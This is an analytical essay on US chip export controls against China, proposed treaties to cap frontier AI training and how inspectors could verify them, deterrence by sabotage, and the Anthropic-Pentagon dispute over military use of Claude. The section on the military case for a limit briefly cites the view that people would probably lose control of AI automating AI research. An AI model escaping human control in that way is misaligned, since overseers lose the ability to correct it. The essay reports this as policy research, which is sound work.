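Before October 2022, the US government blocked sales of cutting-edge chips to the Chinese military but allowed sales to Chinese companies, and shell companies passed some of the chips on to the military. On 7 October 2022, it extended the ban on high-end AI chips to every buyer in China. It also restricted exports of chipmaking equipment and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

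Nvidia then offered China slightly slower chips that fell outside the limits. The Commerce Department found them nearly as good for training AI and restricted them too in October 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek used one of these types of chip, the H800, to train its R1 model.

The Dutch and Japanese controls were the first real success in getting allies to cooperate, but they started late. Both governments announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan didn't begin enforcement until July and the Netherlands until September. Chinese factories used the delay to stockpile equipment. In June and July 2023, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

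Chips also got past export controls through deception. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights found TSMC-made components in an AI processor from Huawei, which TSMC had stopped supplying in 2020. The Chinese design company Sophgo had ordered the chips from TSMC and passed them to Huawei, according to reporting cited by CSIS. American rules that took effect in January 2025 made manufacturers check more carefully who their customers were. Another Chinese firm, Bitmain, gained Taiwanese expertise by getting engineers in Taiwan to work for it remotely.

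That same January, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. This left companies unsure which older restrictions still applied, especially to Chinese subsidiaries in third countries. On 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that sales of advanced chips need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent company is based in China, wherever the buyer is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible 18-month gap in which Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips abroad without licences, though American officials dispute that it existed. Lawyers quoted in Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) regard the guidance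 as a clarification rather than a new restriction.

The United States next restricted the renting of chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips if the seller knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies from China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 15,840 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence.

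The threshold applies to a single data centre or a group that works as one. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H200s at each of several unconnected sites. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but well enough for running many copies of a finished model. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of shops and social media. The same chips can run exempt and restricted workloads, so somebody has to check what customers run.

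The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) names Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a higher than normal risk of diversion. Most advanced chips bound for them now need a licence, unless the buyer is an American company. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or lose status in the American control system. The United States is using its position in chip design to press countries that make no advanced chips into policing their own data centres.

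The United States may soon press the Netherlands harder as well. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would restrict China's access to the more capable deep ultraviolet machines and to servicing for machines it already has. Allies would have 150 days to align their own controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) says Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. People's Daily Online and Xinhua belong to the Chinese state or the Communist Party and have an interest in exaggerating disputes between the United States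 and its allies, but the European officials made their objections in public.

### What China can buy and what it can make

The most powerful Nvidia chip that China may buy is the H200, which is older than the Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips that Nvidia sells elsewhere. The US began to consider H200 licences case by case in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of its data-centre revenue, but had stopped shipping them by mid-November without explaining why.

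Beijing has limited Chinese purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips at least as much as Washington has. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that an American official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Chinese officials told leading AI companies that month that they could buy some H200s if they justified the number, and that the total might be below 200,000. By November, about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, although several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

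Beijing is protecting its own chipmakers, which have grown quickly. Huawei's Eric Xu has said that the company's Ascend processors now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Analysts expect Chinese firms to take 90% of the country's AI accelerator market (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*).

Market share is a poor measure of how much computing China has. If Chinese firms make 30 units and imports fall from 70 to 3, the domestic share rises from 30% to 91% even though the firms make no more chips. The products and their costs are better evidence. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei plans to have its next processor, the Ascend 960DT, ready in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s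 best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) notes that Huawei still trails Nvidia's best chips. Memory is a weak point. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50% within two months because memory from the world's main producers had become so expensive. Huawei is developing its own memory, and China's CXMT has begun mass production of a new generation of DRAM. China can supply itself with useful AI chips, but probably not yet with as many, or as good, as its companies want.

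### What one holdout costs

If ten suppliers each sell a country 10 units of computing a year and nine of them stop, the country's annual supply falls from 100 units to 10. If the tenth supplier then builds new factories to meet the unmet demand and raises its sales to 40 units, the cut is 60 units instead of 90. The table shows how the result changes with how much the tenth supplier can expand.

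| The tenth supplier | Computing the country receives | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10 units | 10 | 90 |
| Grows to 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Grows to 40, but the extra 30 units are half as powerful | 25 | 75 |
| Grows to 100 | 100 | 0 |

The nine suppliers give up the same sales in every row, but the benefit depends on how much the tenth supplier can expand. A chipmaker needs machines to expand, so if the nine include the only makers of those machines, they can keep the tenth supplier's expansion close to the level in the first row.

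China's own chip industry will never join the United States and its allies in restricting supply, so controls on chipmaking equipment matter more in the long run than controls on chips. An H200 that reaches China adds one processor, while a lithography machine can help make processors for years. This is a good argument for the aim of the MATCH Act, though not necessarily for its method. It also makes Washington's priorities look odd, since the Dutch had controlled exports of the most advanced machines for three years before the United States restricted AI chips across China.

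### The Cold War precedent

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, to keep militarily useful goods from communist countries. Members agreed on common lists, each had a veto, and national governments issued the licences.

In COCOM's best-known failure, a single company, Toshiba Machine of Japan, broke the rules by supplying the Soviet Union with advanced milling machines for submarine propellers. American intelligence discovered the sales in 1987. Under American pressure, Japan rewrote much of its export law, the same law it used to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023. The sales did serious damage, but the response left the coalition stronger. South Korea was not a member but signed a memorandum with Washington to follow the same restrictions.

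Soviet computers fell well behind Western ones during those decades. It is hard to tell how much COCOM contributed, because central planning would have held Soviet computing back anyway.

COCOM's members also had less to lose, because they faced a common military threat and did little trade with the Soviet bloc. China, by contrast, took about half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment in the first three quarters of 2024. It also took about 60% of South Korea's chip exports in 2022, although some of those chips went to companies such as Apple that assemble their products there.

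Today's governments also lack a committee like COCOM. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and needs every member's agreement to add an item, which can take up to three years. Its founding document rules out controls against any particular state. The United States has worked around it through separate deals, such as the reported one with the Netherlands and Japan. A small group can move faster, but each deal depends on which governments are in power. The present coalition has an easier job than COCOM in one respect, because a handful of companies control the steps that matter most for AI chips, while COCOM had to police thousands of products from many sellers.

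### Which military risks do chip limits reduce?

Chip limits mainly affect the race for frontier AI. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips or more, working together for months, and running it for millions of users also takes many. A country with half as many chips has to train smaller models, train more slowly, or serve fewer users.

Restrictions on advanced chips do very little to limit the use of AI in drones. An Nvidia H200 chip draws about 700 watts, more than a small drone could spare. Software that recognises a vehicle can run on a processor like the one in a phone, and dozens of firms sell such processors. A program that sorts radar signals for a nuclear warning system is also small compared with a frontier model, and China could run it on chips it makes today.

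Even for larger systems, a government can supply its armed forces first. If a country has a million advanced chips and its army needs 20,000, a 60% cut leaves 400,000, so the army still gets all it needs, and companies and universities bear the loss. Controls restrain a military programme only when it needs a large share of the national supply, as an attempt to train the world's most capable model would.

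The best argument for controls is that they work without trust. The United States does not have to inspect Chinese data centres or rely on Chinese promises, which matters greatly in a prisoner's dilemma. Controls may also give laboratories more time for safety work. A laboratory a year ahead of its rivals can spend three months testing a model before release and keep most of its lead, whereas one only two months ahead would fall behind. If governments ever agree to limit frontier AI, they will find it easier to track chips that come from a few known factories.

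There is fair evidence that the controls have slowed China. When Beijing allowed limited H200 purchases in July, analysts said it wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*). There is much weaker evidence that the time gained has made anyone safer. A lead over China allows a company to be more cautious, but a company under pressure from its American competitors may use the extra months to build its next model instead.

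### Could the controls make matters worse?

Critics think chip export controls could backfire, first by intensifying the rivalry between the United States and China. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, said of China: "No way are we going to let them catch up." A Chinese official who takes this at face value will conclude that the United States wants a permanent lead, which is the belief most likely to drive a reckless race or an attack on a data centre. Supporters can rightly reply that the controls have not made talks impossible, since the two governments set up an AI dialogue and an incident channel in 2026 while the controls were in force. But agreeing to talk requires much smaller concessions than agreeing to restraint. The critics' objection is therefore still serious, and it gets stronger the closer either country believes it is to a decisive advantage.

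Export controls probably also weaken Taiwan's protection against a Chinese invasion a little. Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, called its chip industry a "silicon shield" in 2021, because a war that destroyed it would hurt everyone, China included. China has less to lose from such a war if it can't buy TSMC's best chips, but TSMC still makes many less advanced chips that Chinese companies need, and China would lose far more than its chip supply by invading. Nobody knows how much the shield deterred China before the controls.

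Critics also blame the controls for China's drive to make its own chips. Chinese planners had already begun that drive in earnest in 2018, after the United States cut off the telecommunications company ZTE. They listed their weakest points, stockpiled chips and paid large subsidies. Beijing's refusal to let in most of the H200s suggests that it would now pursue self-sufficiency even if Washington lifted every restriction. The controls did help the drive by giving Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia. Selling chips freely now would not undo that, and it would give China more computing power in the meantime.

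China can retaliate by restricting mineral exports. In 2020 Xi called for making foreign supply chains more dependent on China to deter other countries from cutting it off. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, began requiring licences to export several rare earths in April 2025, and announced much wider controls that October. The threat worked at least once, because after Trump and Xi met in South Korea later that month, Beijing suspended the October measures for a year and Washington suspended a rule that would have extended its restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. Other countries can open mines and refineries, just as China can build chip factories, but that takes years, and until then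 Beijing can respond to each new American control with economic harm.

Export controls cost some members of the coalition more than others. Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States must acknowledge and offset its allies' losses if it wants their cooperation to last. In 2023, some officials and business leaders in Tokyo worried that following Washington would provoke Beijing and harm Japanese firms with many Chinese customers. American policy has also been inconsistent. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the same autumn that Congress was considering making ASML give up more of its Chinese business.

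One reply is that allies benefit from a slower Chinese military build-up and should share the cost. The Dutch defence ministry accepted much of this in a 2020 internal memo, concluding that continued exports would make it more likely that a NATO member would one day have to defend itself against advanced weapons. But this doesn't settle how to divide the cost. Washington could compensate allies, as the Montreal Protocol did for poorer countries, or guarantee them orders from American factories. So far it has mostly offered to exempt countries from its own rules if they adopt equivalent ones.

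The Dutch case suggests that persuasion can work. The first Trump administration reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence in 2019, and the Dutch government held back ASML's most advanced machines. It extended the controls in 2023 and several times after that, always under Dutch law. It is now in a dispute with Washington over a bill that would take that decision away from it.

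## Who would have to join a verified limit on the most capable AI?

Export controls are meant to slow China's AI development while American companies continue theirs. Some researchers think it would be dangerous for anyone, including the United States, to build much more capable AI soon. If they are right, a limit would have to bind both countries, and each would want proof that the other was complying.

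### The military case for a limit

Armed forces could use frontier AI to invent weapons as well as to operate them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could speed up every kind of military research at once. It might develop a cyberweapon that could wreck a rival's infrastructure while leaving the rival's nuclear forces intact. Or it might find a way to locate all of the rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, so that the rival's nuclear deterrent would no longer protect it.

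Hendrycks and colleagues expect the greatest danger when AI takes over AI research. Suppose one AI does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and its owner runs 10,000 copies. Even if progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. They think people would probably lose control of such a process. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of more than 10% if the alternative was to fall behind.

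Fear of such a project could lead a rival to attack it, much as the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

Some of these weapons may be impossible no matter how clever the designer is. Seawater, for example, absorbs most of the signals that could reveal a submarine. Much faster research is easier to imagine, and it would alarm a rival even if nobody knew what it would produce.

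### The draft agreement of 2025

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. Their main fear is that nobody could control it, and they treat the danger of war as a further reason to stop its development. They admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

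The limits apply to training, the process that creates or improves a model. They cap the number of arithmetic operations a training run can use, because nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No restriction |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approved methods only, with written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
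| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³, to improve a model older than the agreement | Banned |

These limits are low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models but could not train new ones on the same scale.

The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and each would have a veto. A technical body would run the inspections and could tighten the limits for thirty days in an emergency. Other countries could join the agreement, but they would vote only if the council admitted them.

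Inspectors would enforce the limits by keeping track of chips, using Nvidia's H100 as the unit of computing power:

1. Within 120 days, each member finds every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The owners keep their chips but must house them in declared facilities.
2. Members update their lists at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before they move any chips.
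3. Monitors follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. A factory that they cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips.
4. At the data centre, inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic show whether anyone is doing banned training. If the inspectors can't tell, the operator must switch the chips off.
5. A member that suspects a hidden site can ask for a challenge inspection. Once the council approves, the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

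A developer running 16 H100s very efficiently would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A cluster small enough to escape the rules is therefore too slow to be much use for banned training.

The fifth step has a serious weakness because the council approves inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own soil. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries everything the technical body learns and leaving them free to gather more with spies and satellites. If the United States suspected a hidden Chinese site and China refused access, the draft would let the United States impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the site. But the use of force would require credible evidence of banned work, which an inspection was supposed to provide.

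Non-members would face the same penalties if they tried to build superintelligence, and members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them. Members would promise not to retaliate for an attack that followed these rules. Non-members would not have made that promise, and if one had nuclear weapons, attacking it to prevent a catastrophe could cause another. A member would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its larger chip clusters before leaving. Scher and colleagues wrote these terms with North Korea in mind, because it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then built nuclear weapons and kept them despite sanctions.

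### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would let frontier training continue under supervision. He proposes four institutions:

- National regulators would check the risks of very large training runs beforehand and might eventually have to approve a model's release. Belfield takes 10²⁶ operations as the level for extra scrutiny, a hundred times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training.
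- An International AI Agency would set common standards and check that countries met them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power. It would also help countries share the benefits of AI.
- A Secure Chips Agreement would make access to the best chips depend on meeting those standards.
- A partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training itself, at well-guarded sites.

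The Secure Chips Agreement takes its central bargain from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to states that don't comply with IAEA safeguards. A country that wanted large numbers of advanced chips would have to regulate frontier AI at home and keep track of its chips. If it refused, members would stop selling to it, and its existing chips would soon be out of date.

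By Belfield's count, a verified limit on the most capable AI would need only five founders, the chip-supplying states other than Germany. Reports from six companies could provide a basic register of chip owners. Belfield expects the proposed International AI Agency to start without China because of hostility between the US and China, Chinese anger at the chip controls and Western fear of espionage.

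A coalition without China would be easier to form, but it could not limit the two leading developers. The United States would be regulating itself, and China could keep training models on its own chips. The plan is better suited to chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, though Belfield admits that they might resent it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has drawn similar complaints because it allows only some states to have nuclear weapons. The same arrangement would be much more powerful if Washington and Beijing agreed on limits first and then used it to bring in everyone else, which is roughly how the draft treaty works.

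### Who has to join depends on how long it must last

A pause of a year or two might need only the United States and China, but it would need both. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the same situation and calculates that a company starting six months behind would take twelve months to catch up, because a follower that learns mostly from the leader has less to learn as it gets closer. If both countries stopped, Scher and colleagues think the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

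A longer pause would require the chip-supplying states to join, because they control the flow of new chips. Without them, more chips could end up at hidden sites every year. China would also have to admit monitors to its own chip factories. China would not let Taiwan sign as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites. Taiwan is not in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the IAEA inspects its sites through an agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

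States that host large data centres can demand sales records, read electricity meters and search buildings, which foreign governments can't do. If one of these states stays out, a company barred from training a model at home can rent chips there. Belfield calls such a place a "compute haven". A ban on chip sales would gradually weaken it, since AI chips usually last only a few years, but too slowly to stop a training run already planned. Cloud companies can report suspicious customers, much as banks do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that this would miss organisations that own their computers, since they don't need a cloud company. The host government would have to find those computers itself.

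The agreement might eventually need nearly every country to join. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²², after four years. Someone with 16 H100s, the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored, could then train it in nine days.

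| Who joins | What they contribute | What happens without them |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | They stop the leading developers | The other catches up within about a year |
| Chip-supplying states | They keep track of new chips | Hidden stocks grow every year |
| States with large data centres | They search for clusters and check who uses them | Developers train models abroad |
| Nearly all other states | They stop small projects as training gets cheaper | The limit fails within several years |

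The draft tries to put off the last stage by restricting research that would make training more efficient. Governments would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But millions of people have basic AI skills, and a new method might need only a few people and ordinary computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments could check compliance with such rules. Inspection is easier because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and few people can advance the frontier. But research will probably be automated, which would make inspection harder because interviews reveal little about work that AI systems do.

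### What inspectors could check today

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three tasks: watching known chips, following new ones and finding hidden ones. Finding hidden chips is the main problem. They expect the other two tasks to remain feasible as training gets cheaper, because inspectors can always shut down a known site and only a few factories make the chips.

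A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of power and usually needs large cooling towers that show up in satellite images. Smaller sites use the same kind of chiller as hospitals and hotels. In one test, software that looks for data centres in such images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The times in the table are Scher and colleagues' estimates, which assume very efficient training.

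| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Could outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very probably, because it is difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Usually, unless the owner hides it deliberately |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Only with difficulty |
| 100 | 117 days | Hardly, since it fits in a 12-metre container |

Outsiders therefore can't reliably find clusters unless the clusters are several hundred times larger than the draft's limit of 16 H100s. An honest government could find many of the smaller ones with its own police and records, but one that wanted to cheat could let them keep running.

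A higher limit would make cheating harder. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban only training above 10²⁷ operations. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach that level. But developers could legally train models with a thousand times as much computation as the 2025 draft allows. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous such models would be, and nobody can measure that in advance.

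Sales records also help. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, although it has identified the buildings for only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten think the owners of most of the rest could be traced, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for 100 hidden sites of 10,000 chips each. Intelligence agencies may already know much more. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study.

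Once a site is known, inspectors can watch it with existing tools. They can also make training harder by requiring slow cables between the chips, because chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to check an operator's claims afterwards. A device records a short mathematical fingerprint of all data entering or leaving the site, and the operator later has to show that the work it declared would have produced the same fingerprints. Inspectors would still need to confirm that the declared work was allowed.

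Reliable checks built into the chips are further off. A 2024 estimate said they would take two to five years to develop if the opponent is a competent state that fears getting caught. Scher and colleagues had seen no significant progress by late 2025 and kept the same range. Once the checks are developed, manufacturers might need four years to replace the old chips, or one to two years to modify them. Until then, inspectors would have to be physically present, or the chips would have to stay off.

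Checking what finished models do is harder still. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this mattered less because it was not clear that existing models could do much to create superintelligence. Models have improved a great deal since then, so an agreement today might have to restrict what they do as well as how developers train new ones.

### Secret military sites

Armed forces and intelligence agencies already run secret data centres, many of which have more than 16 H100s. They will not want Chinese or American inspectors inside. If the treaty exempted these sites, either country could do its banned training at an army base. A base with 10,000 H100s could exceed the draft's limit in just over a day.

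Scher and colleagues propose a compromise in which sensitive sites would still have to prove that they were not training banned models, but could rely more on automatic checks and admit foreigners less often. Generals would find this agreement easier to accept, but it would depend most on the least mature technology. It could also seem unfair to countries whose civilian data centres were checked more closely.

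Past treaties offer a partial model for inspections. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors outside certain factories could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles coming out, but could not enter. Inspectors outside a data centre could similarly measure its power use and network traffic. These measurements would reveal some things about the work inside, but Scher and colleagues doubt they would be enough to rule out banned training. A government could make verification easier by keeping routine military work, such as processing radar data, on small clusters and declaring the large ones.

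Armies could keep the AI they already use, because the draft mainly restricts new training. But they would have to forgo much better AI and trust that their rival was doing the same. A single secret site that inspectors could not explain could therefore end the agreement, even if nobody was cheating there.

### A pause gets harder to keep

Even if an agreement worked well at first, factories would keep making chips, so a country that decided to cheat could advance faster each year. In Gan's model of a pause between two powers, available computing power doubles every six months, so after two years a cheating country has 16 times as much. Because more chips bring diminishing returns, its research speeds up only about fourfold.

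At the start, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, but after two years it would need less than six. The leader has to detect the cheating and respond within that time, so it must spend more on monitoring as that time shrinks. In Gan's example, after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the parties. The agreement could last nearly 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but would not be worth starting if it cost twice as much.

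The AI Futures Project, a research group, has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040. Gan's figures suggest that this is far too long without better terms. But the figures depend on assumptions about what each government values, so they are more useful for identifying what makes a pause fail than for predicting when it will fail. Gan also counts only the money spent on monitoring, though an army might care more about the secrets that monitoring would reveal.

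The draft allows the council to cap annual chip production to extend the pause, and such a cap would again depend on the chip-supplying states. Gan also finds that a pause is easier to enforce when the follower has far fewer chips than the leader. American export controls may therefore make an agreement safer for Washington, but they also give Beijing a reason to refuse one that would preserve its disadvantage.

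### Threatening sabotage instead

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the great powers will agree to a pause, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger one and each side would suspect the other of secret work. Recent research on verification weakens the objection about secret work for large data centres, but not for small ones.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that fear of sabotage can restrain the United States and China without a treaty. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If China believed that an American project was about to give the United States permanent dominance, or get out of control, it would try to disable the project. American leaders know this, so they have little reason to start one. The threat of American sabotage deters China in the same way.

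A government would begin with spying. It might then secretly corrupt a rival's training data or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the rival's power supply, and then use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence is impractical. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and a spy could still get in.

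No state needs anyone's permission to make such a threat. To keep it from starting a war, however, Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to share a good many understandings:

- They should know which projects would provoke an attack, so that nobody bombs a data centre that only runs ordinary consumer services.
- They should agree on the order of escalation, so that neither side mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war.
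- They should leave their data centres exposed and build them far from cities.
- They should keep large numbers of chips away from reckless governments, which requires help from the chip-supplying states.

Hendrycks and colleagues would also use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Their plan therefore needs much of the cooperation it was supposed to avoid, and Fujimoto and Benz count the plan as a form of arms control.

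*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes sabotage as a possible default if governments reach no agreement. This arrangement would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects clearly and disrupt them. The hidden sites that could defeat a treaty would therefore also undermine deterrence by sabotage.

Secret sabotage also makes a poor warning. Hendrycks and colleagues like it because training often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, so the victim may not realise it was attacked. But a victim that doesn't know may just repair the damage and try again. Open sabotage would send a clear message, but it would also pressure the victim to retaliate. Stuxnet is not a very reassuring precedent. This cyberweapon, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010, yet both countries still bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Unlike Iran,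 China has nuclear weapons with which it could respond.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that threats of sabotage deter only leaders who believe them, and some important official may never have heard them. The deterrent will probably also be temporary, because better chips and methods will allow smaller projects, which are harder to find. The paper accepts that the threats raise the risk of escalation, but so does an unrestrained race. If the threats slow development, they also give researchers more time to make AI safe. This is a good argument for preferring the threats to a race, but it doesn't show that sabotage is better than an agreement.

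Like deterrence, the draft treaty ultimately relies on threats of force. The main difference is that its members would first agree on a numerical limit, inspect one another and try sanctions. Under deterrence alone, any state with the means to attack could decide for itself that a rival had gone too far. Russia, for example, might start a conflict over an American project that China had decided to tolerate.

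## What cooperation is needed from companies?

Private companies train most of the models that a treaty on frontier AI would limit, and many of these companies also sell to armed forces. A company can therefore restrain military AI even if no law or treaty requires it. How much that achieves depends on whether armed forces can buy something similar elsewhere.

### What companies know and control

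A developer decides who may use its model, on what terms and in what form. If the developer manages the computers that run the model, it can filter requests and cut off a customer, but it loses most of that power if it delivers a copy to a military network. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, delivered copies and limited their military use only by contract. Once a copy is in place, Anthropic can't read the military's requests, alter the model or shut it down, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

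Developers also know a good deal about how their models fail. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it for operations, partly by comparing its answers with people's, but such tests mostly find the faults that someone thought to look for. The developer has usually seen more of a model's faults, because it trained the model and has many other customers.

Armies also need cooperation from weapons makers. A drone's manufacturer knows in what weather the drone's target recognition failed during trials, and its engineers decide whether the drone records why it fired. An army can require the trial results and firing records in the contract, but it may not think to ask for them. Chip makers such as Nvidia matter too, though governments already control their exports through licences.

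### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon AI contract.

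Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal shortly before the talks collapsed, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that current law lets agencies buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble these records into a full picture of anyone's life. He accepted partly autonomous weapons like those Ukraine uses, and thought that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence. But he wrote that current models were "simply not reliable enough" for full autonomy, and that the Pentagon had not accepted an offer to work on the problem together.

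Neither restriction covers the most serious danger, a mistaken nuclear launch. Anthropic was willing to supply Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and offensive cyber operations. A faulty analysis could mislead a president in a nuclear crisis even if no autonomous weapon was involved.

The Pentagon denied wanting either of the uses that Anthropic ruled out. Its spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by DW, called mass surveillance illegal and said the military did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. The main dispute was over who would decide in doubtful cases. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's compromise came with wording that would let it disregard the safeguards "at will". The Pentagon had a reasonable worry that commanders would have to wait for a supplier's answer during an attack. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary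 who led the talks, Anthropic suggested in December 2025 that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. A formal letter followed on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the law cited in the letter covered only work on Pentagon contracts. He also offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost while the military changed vendors.

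### Two courts, two answers

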